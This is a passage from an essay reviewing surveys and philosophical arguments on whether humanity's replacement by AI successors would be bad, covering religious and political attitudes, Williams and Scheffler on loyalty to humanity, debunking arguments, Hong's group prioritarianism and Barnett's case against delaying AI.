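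People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, yet they also supported extreme action, which is puzzling. In an interview with DW, Billet suggested that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe that they have a personal role to play and that a utopia will follow. The same belief might explain their support for extreme action, since someone with a role in the final struggle has a reason to fight. In the Pew survey, 20% of Americans thought Jesus would return after the world had sunk to a low point, while 3% expected him to return after a time of peace and prosperity. The larger group could see a catastrophe as a hopeful sign even if it frightened them.

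Beliefs about the end of the world still predicted people's answers after accounting for conservatism, neuroticism, conspiracy thinking and religious fundamentalism. But the researchers didn't change anyone's beliefs, so they can't show that the beliefs caused the answers. For example, someone who already distrusts the government may find it comforting to think that only God can prevent a disaster. The studies also included only North Americans, none of them Hindu or Buddhist. People who think of time as a cycle, or expect to be reborn, may not imagine a final end.

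PsyPost describes a series of experiments in which participants read an article arguing that the world would end. In one experiment, some participants first answered questions about symbolic immortality, the idea of living on through things such as one's children or work. Among people who believed strongly in an immortal soul, those who had answered these questions agreed less with the article. Perhaps people who expect to live on in heaven have less need for the world to continue, until something reminds them of what they will leave behind. The experiment had only 80 participants, spread over several groups, so this is only a suggestion worth testing.

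Studies of climate change also give mixed results. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* cites a study of young American evangelicals who saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal rather than outright destruction. Hoping for such a renewal gives them no reason to accept AI successors.

### Religion, artificial minds and enhancement

Religious believers may care less about a sentient machine for at least two reasons. Some may think that only God can give a being a soul, and so doubt that the machine feels anything. Others may accept that it feels but hold that humans matter more because God made them in his own image. Evidence that a machine can suffer might change the minds of the first group but not the second.

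Ikari's American results fit the second reason slightly better. Religious belief stopped predicting concern for robots once the analysis included anthropocentrism, which is mostly about the special status of humans. But the effect of religious belief was tiny to begin with, and the survey didn't describe the robots as having feelings.

The other evidence is indirect. The AI researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed were much less religious than the public and much less likely to want a ban on AI with subjective experience, but they also differed in sex, education and occupation. In Laakasuo's studies, people who cared more about moral purity were more likely to condemn mind uploading. Religious people often care more about purity, so they might object more to uploading and perhaps to other kinds of enhancement. Researchers could test this by asking believers and nonbelievers about the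 same enhancement and varying whether it cures a disease or changes human nature.

### Politics, age and concern for the future

In the United States, Democrats and Republicans seem to differ more over the pace of AI than over whether humans should stay in charge. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reported, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast, but the parties hardly differed on keeping it under human control.

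Political differences over the danger can also appear quickly. In 2023, YouGov found liberals slightly less likely than conservatives to be concerned about AI ending humanity, but they are now 17 points more likely. People's basic values rarely change that fast, so the new gap probably comes from the news, party politics or a changed view of the risk, and isn't evidence that liberals now care more about humanity's survival.

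Surveys about future generations come closer to measuring values. The Conversation (2026) reports two surveys with a total of 1,000 American adults, selected to match the population in age, gender, race or ethnicity, and politics. People in one survey gave their own views, and people in the other guessed what the average American thought. The first group said they cared a good deal about future generations, more than the second group guessed. The researchers see this gap as a misperception of other people, but respondents may also have exaggerated their own concern because it sounds selfish to say that you don't care about your descendants, in which case the guesses were more accurate than they appear.

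According to *Who Cares About the Future?*, existing theories make conflicting predictions about how social and demographic differences affect people's concern for their own and others' futures. A conservative might want to preserve traditions for centuries, or might put duties to family and country before duties to strangers in the distant future. A religious person might feel responsible for God's creation but expect God to end it.

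Utilitarianism should make people care more about the distant future, because it counts happiness equally whenever it occurs. But people can also care about the distant future for other reasons, and Syropoulos and colleagues treated utilitarianism as a related but separate belief when they developed their measure of concern for distant generations. The largest group difference in judgments of extinction is still between the public and effective altruists, many of whom are sympathetic to utilitarianism. Among participants in Schubert's control groups who were asked the key question, effective altruists were nearly four times as likely as the British public to find extinction uniquely bad. This is a difference in values, because everyone read about the same outcomes and nobody had to estimate how likely they were.

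Differences in how age groups judge the risk of extinction can be mistaken for differences in values. In YouGov's British poll, people aged 18 to 24 were about three times as likely as those over 65 to expect extinction in their lifetime. A 21-year-old in Britain can expect to live about 60 more years and a 75-year-old about 12, so even if both thought the risk was the same every year, the younger one would see a far greater chance of extinction in their lifetime. In Tonn's survey, where respondents were asked whether humans would ever become extinct, older people were more likely to say yes. The studies in which older people gave more priority to the present are better evidence of a difference in values, because participants were asked directly whose interests should come first.

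## Whether these intuitions should count in ethics

Schubert and colleagues point out that Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about extinction, and their experiments confirmed his prediction. Parfit did not take the expected disagreement as a reason to change his mind. The experiments do not show whether the public's answers give anyone a reason to think he was wrong. Philosophers call a judgment that seems right without any argument an intuition, and they disagree about how much weight intuitions deserve.

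### Intuitions as evidence

One reason to take intuitions seriously is that ethics has little else to start from. We can't measure whether it would be bad for machines to replace us, as a physicist can check a theory against a measurement. The usual method, which the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, is to start with judgments about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure. For example, someone who accepts the impartial welfare view may find it unacceptable that the view could require us to hand the Earth to happier machines. They can then give up the principle, amend it, or accept the conclusion. Critics of intuitions depend on them too, since the impartial welfare view rests on the intuition that suffering is bad.

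Rawls did not count judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Many survey answers would fail this standard, because respondents take only a few seconds and every human stands to gain from the view that humans come first. But a judge with nothing at stake would be hard to find, since a sentient machine would have an interest in the answer too.

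Moral uncertainty might give a philosopher a reason to care about other people's intuitions, which reflective equilibrium does not. Someone who isn't sure which view is right can treat wide agreement as evidence. If 1,001 people judged independently and each had a 51% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 74% of the time, but that would fall to about 26% if each person's chance were 49%. And if everyone had the same bias, asking more people wouldn't correct it. Humans could easily share a bias on this question, because they all belong to the species whose importance is being judged.

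Uncertainty about which moral view is right also gives us a reason for caution, because a society that keeps humans can still choose succession later, whereas one that has replaced them probably can't go back. Expected value gives a weaker reason, because the result depends on how we compare units of value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed way to do that. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a view on which replacing humanity would gain 10 units of value, and 10% confident in a view on which it would lose 100. The expected result is a loss of one unit (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), so they should decline even though they think replacement would probably be good. But if the gain were 1,000 units, the same calculation would favour replacement.

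### A say in one's own future

People may be entitled to a say in their own future even if they are wrong about ethics. A patient can refuse an operation that would help them, even if the surgeon is certain of the benefits. By the same principle, a few companies would have no right to replace humanity against most people's wishes, even if the successors were happier and kinder than we are.

This democratic argument does not rely on people's opinions as evidence, so it applies even if those opinions are biased or badly reasoned. For the same reason, it can't settle whether succession would be good, and a philosopher who is outvoted has a reason to accept the result but not to change their mind.

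The democratic argument also has limits. Animals, future generations and any sentient machines would be affected without having a vote, so a majority isn't entitled to do whatever it likes to them. Even if a majority favoured succession, it is doubtful that it could consent to the end of humanity on behalf of everyone else. A survey of an online panel gives a government at most some idea of how people might vote, because the panel is not an electorate.

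### Loyalty to humanity

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams defends putting humans first. He argues that nothing is important or unimportant from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People who favour humans can therefore mean only that humans matter more to us, without claiming that humans matter more in some absolute sense.

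Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularised the term "speciesism", compares the preference for human beings to racism and sexism. Williams sees important differences. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about their victims' intelligence or character. People who try to rescue human beings from a burning building don't rely on such claims, because "they're human" is reason enough. Women and black people could also argue back, so a white man who asked only how "we" should treat "them" was already prejudiced. Williams thinks that this is the only question there can be about animals. But this second difference would not justify a preference for humans over machines that could argue their own case.

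Singer would judge each individual by properties such as self-awareness, not by its species. Williams asks why those properties should matter morally when being human does not. If the answer is that we value them, Williams replies that we value being human too.

Many utilitarians appeal to an imaginary observer who knows everything and cares equally about all suffering. Williams thought that anyone who felt all the world's suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to destroy the planet. Singer replied that the observer would also take account of happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that no sane person could bear so much suffering, however much joy came with it. That may be true, but we can count strangers' pain equally without feeling it, as a health service tries to do when deciding which treatments to fund.

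Williams also imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. Some people might collaborate with them on principle, while others would resist out of loyalty to their species. Williams thinks we already rely on this kind of loyalty whenever we give people special consideration because they are human. He ends by asking, "Which side are you on?" Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, was "I'm on the side that does what is right". The same question applies to succession if we replace the aliens with happy AI systems.

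Bernard Williams shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense without any backing from the universe. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, an outline of his essay with objections, points out (rightly, it seems) that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view either, because a person can judge from a human point of view that humans are not more important than other beings.

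The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species is an arbitrary biological category. He thinks we would hardly care if we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon. Grau agrees, but says this is because those people would still be human in the everyday sense. If so, loyalty to humanity might extend to uploaded minds, or even to machines that had lived among us as people, which would make it a weaker objection to some kinds of AI succession.

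Many participants in the experiments seem to have had the kind of preference Williams defends. Most did not seem to think humans were inherently worth more, since they wanted a neutral alien to flip a coin between a human and an equally intelligent alien. But participants also treated aliens better than monkeys whose minds they considered similar, which loyalty to humans can't explain and Williams's argument does not justify.

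### Why it matters that others come after us

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. By "afterlife" Scheffler means other people living on after us. Few of us would be indifferent to the news, or would weigh the end of all joy against the end of all torture to decide whether it was good on balance. Many activities would seem less worthwhile. Cancer researchers, for example, often work towards cures they don't expect to live to see, and might lose their motivation if nobody would be left to benefit.

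In the asteroid story, everyone we love dies too, so Scheffler turns to a case without that loss. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans have become infertile, so nobody has to die early but there will be no more generations. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. James imagines them losing interest even in sex, and finding little pleasure in music or food. Yet we already know that everyone now alive will die, and few people conclude that their work is therefore pointless. Scheffler infers that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

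Scheffler acknowledges that the conjecture is a prediction about how people would behave, and none of the surveys asked people how they would live if they belonged to the last generation. A critic might say that people would simply be disappointed because they had expected humanity to continue. Scheffler thinks people who had grown up knowing they were the last generation would never have had much confidence in their activities.

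Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, argues that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from our attachments and our wish to preserve what we value, not from a duty to promote the good. According to the philosopher Hilary Greaves, he identifies four kinds of reason, based on interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. AI successors might satisfy some of them. If machines completed our scientific projects and preserved our music, much of what we do now might still have a point. But our love of humanity is for this species, not for whatever could do its work. Only some of Scheffler's reasons therefore count against a future in which AI systems carry on what we care about.

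### What causes people to favour humans

A debunking argument is a case for trusting a belief less because of what causes people to hold it. Singer argues that natural selection favoured ancestors who cared most about their relatives and allies, whether or not those people mattered more than others. We would therefore feel partial to our own kind even if partiality were a mistake.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional reactions, which evolution, culture and personal experience have adapted to familiar situations. Greene thinks we should switch to manual mode for unfamiliar problems and reason about the consequences. Nobody has experience of being replaced by machines, so on this view our first reaction to the idea is a poor guide.

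The evolutionary explanation fits loyalty to family better than loyalty to a species. Children favour humans over animals much less than adults do, which suggests that people learn the preference at least partly from their culture. But a learned preference may be no more reliable than an evolved one, especially if people benefit from holding it.

The philosopher Guy Kahane objects that arguments like Singer's would discredit too many beliefs. Evolution also explains why pain seems bad to us, since animals that didn't mind being injured left fewer descendants. If an evolutionary cause is enough to discredit a belief, then it discredits most of ethics, including the belief that pain is bad, which the impartial welfare view starts from.

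Singer and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have replied that evolution can't easily explain the principle that everyone's good counts equally. Ancestors who cared as much about strangers as about their own children would have been at a disadvantage, so people probably accept the principle through reasoning. But the principle doesn't tell us what is good for anyone. People may also acquire impartial intuitions from a religion, a philosophy course or their friends, and it isn't obvious that these sources are more reliable than the causes of loyalty.

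Debunking arguments also assume that there is a moral truth that our feelings could miss. Savulescu thinks there is, and that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether we care or not. Williams thought that a person has a reason only if sound reasoning could lead them to it from something that already motivates them. If that is right, discovering why we love humanity does not show that the love is a mistake. Scheffler similarly observes that an evolutionary explanation of parental love would not show that parents don't really love their children. The claim that humans objectively matter more is therefore more vulnerable to debunking arguments than the claim that they matter more to us.

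### The reversal test

People often prefer an arrangement simply because it already exists, which psychologists call status quo bias. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for it in 2006. If someone thinks increasing something would be bad, we ask whether reducing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they should be able to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

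We could apply this to the share of the world's minds that are AI systems, assuming that all the minds are equally happy. If the share is zero now, it can't be reduced, so we would need to ask about an imaginary world. One group could consider whether an all-human world should gradually become half AI, without anyone being killed. Another group could consider whether a half-AI world should become all human in the same way. If most people in both groups oppose the change, they are probably favouring whatever they start with. If people oppose the first change and welcome the second, they prefer humans, and status quo bias doesn't explain their answers.

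In the case of human evolution, few people would want an earlier human species to take our place, and perhaps few want a successor species to do so either. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the species being surveyed were also the best possible inhabitants of the Earth.

Bostrom and Ord allow people to defend the present arrangement by pointing to the costs or risks of changing it. A real handover to AI would be risky and hard to reverse, which is a good reason for caution but not for rejecting the thought experiment's version, in which everything goes well. Attachment, which Scheffler emphasizes, can justify rejecting even that version. Parents who would not exchange their child for a cleverer one aren't making a mistake, although they would have felt the same about a different child. People who are attached to humanity can refuse to replace it for the same reason. The inhabitants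 of a half-AI world would be equally entitled to keep their world, so attachment doesn't show that an all-human world is better.

### Applying the arguments to the experiments

Scope insensitivity is a good reason to distrust some judgments. If people would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, their answers don't reliably measure the value of saving either group. But this objection doesn't apply to a preference for one's own kind, which isn't a judgment about numbers. Parents who would save their own child before five strangers may fully understand that more people would die.

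A person who objects equally to being replaced by a million happy machines and by a trillion may have neglected the numbers or may think they don't matter, and it can be hard to tell which. Researchers could ask the same person to compare the two futures. Someone who says the trillion would be better, but still rejects both, has noticed the difference and has another objection.

Judgments that change with the description of the future raise a different problem. In Schubert's experiments, more people found extinction uniquely bad after the long-term reminder, and more still after reading about a utopia. The reminder probably worked partly because it got people to think about the future, so some of the control group's answers may have been uninformed. Responses to the utopia text are harder to interpret. Losing a wonderful future is worse than losing an ordinary one, so people can give a different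 answer without changing their values or being manipulated. But their answer doesn't show what they think about losing the future we are likely to have. To check for manipulation, researchers could give the same people an equally vivid account of how the future might go badly and see which answer they stand by.

By contrast, Coleman's training in expected value left participants' priorities almost unchanged. A critic could call this stubbornness, since most participants had solved the practice problems. A defender could say that they understood the method but didn't think it should decide how society spends its money, which is a respectable philosophical position. Asking participants what would change their minds might help to distinguish these two explanations. Someone with a considered view should be able to answer, for example by asking for evidence that the spending would reduce the risk.

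### A theory built to keep humanity

The philosopher Frank Hong starts from the intuition that it would be wrong to sacrifice humanity to beings who are better at being happy, and looks for a theory based only on welfare that supports it, but most such theories don't. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare. Replacing the human with the ten minds would increase both total and average welfare. If every such replacement makes the world better, we should continue until no humans are left. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't avoid this conclusion, because all ten minds are happier than the person they replace.

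Hong's solution, called group prioritarianism, gives the extra weight to groups instead of individuals. The more welfare a group already has, the less each additional unit counts. In one version, the value of a group is the square root of its total welfare. If digital minds get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, we should maximise √(1,000y) + √x, where y is the percentage of all resources that goes to digital minds and x is the percentage that goes to humans. The best division gives humans about 0.1%. With a logarithm instead of a square root, each group gets half.

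With the square root, however, losing humanity hardly matters. The best division scores about 316.4 and a world of only digital minds about 316.2, a difference of 0.05%. Most people who find replacement appalling presumably think it is worse than that. With the logarithm, losing either group would be infinitely bad. The choice of formula therefore determines how bad extinction is, and Hong has no independent way to make that choice.

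The theory also depends on how we divide minds into groups. If humans and digital minds form a single group, or if every individual counts as a separate group, replacement is again an improvement under the theory. Hong replies that we have to use our intuitions about fair distribution to decide which groups matter. This method is reflective equilibrium. The argument shows that someone who cares only about welfare can consistently oppose replacement, but it gives people who don't share the original intuition no reason to divide minds this way.

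### Whether the case for delaying AI is speciesist

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species. Advocates of delay often say that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that would leave no civilisation behind. But AI systems that replaced us might build a civilisation with as much welfare as ours would have had. On the impartial welfare view, most of the future's value might then survive.

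Barnett agrees that it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI killed them, but argues that delaying AI could also lead to their deaths. Suppose about 68 million people die each year and AI could prevent all of these deaths, including those from old age. A ten-year pause would result in 680 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or 8.3% of the world's population. If the pause lowered the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would save about 82 million people now alive, on average.

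These figures depend heavily on how much AI could improve medicine. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths during those ten years, the pause would lead to 68 million deaths, few enough for it to be worth it. Advocates of delay may also reasonably expect a larger reduction in risk.

Someone who holds the impartial welfare view can also support delay because AI systems might feel nothing, suffer terribly, or not care about anyone's welfare. Barnett accepts that these arguments are coherent, but says people rarely support them with evidence, and that an AI civilisation could just as well be better than ours. Even if a better and a worse civilisation were equally likely, we would have a reason to wait if we could use the time to find out which to expect.

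Barnett also doubts that most people care much about the species itself. In one imagined future, everyone lives for 100 years in a utopia and dies painlessly, and sentient aliens then settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Barnett expects most people to choose the first future. They probably would, but this would show only that there are some harms they wouldn't accept to preserve the species. In a fairer comparison, the people now alive would have equally good lives in both futures, and only who came afterwards would differ.

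Barnett may be right that a preference for humanity motivates many advocates of delay. But that doesn't make their case a bad one, because Williams and Scheffler offer serious defences of such a preference. And if people are entitled to a say in their own future, they can demand a delay without giving a utilitarian reason.

### What would make an intuition more credible

An intuition is more credible if people give the same answer a month later, or when the question is worded differently. Coleman's two experiments gave conflicting results on how much priority people give to preventing extinction, which makes that intuition less credible. The judgment that extinction would be bad was more consistent across the two American surveys, but different people answered each one, so individuals may still change their minds.

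Agreement across cultures would help rule out local causes, such as a country's religion or news coverage. The agreement between Coleman's small American and Chinese samples is only a start. Even agreement in every country would not rule out a bias that all humans share. AI systems could not provide an independent check if they had learned their moral views from human writing.

For an intuition to count, people should also still hold it after learning the relevant facts and hearing the best arguments against it. Opinions about digital minds don't seem that settled yet, because a short conversation with a chatbot shifted them. A better test would have a random sample of people spend several days questioning both defenders and critics of AI succession, then answer again some months later. Even they would lack a crucial fact, because nobody can yet say whether the machines that replaced us would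 feel anything.
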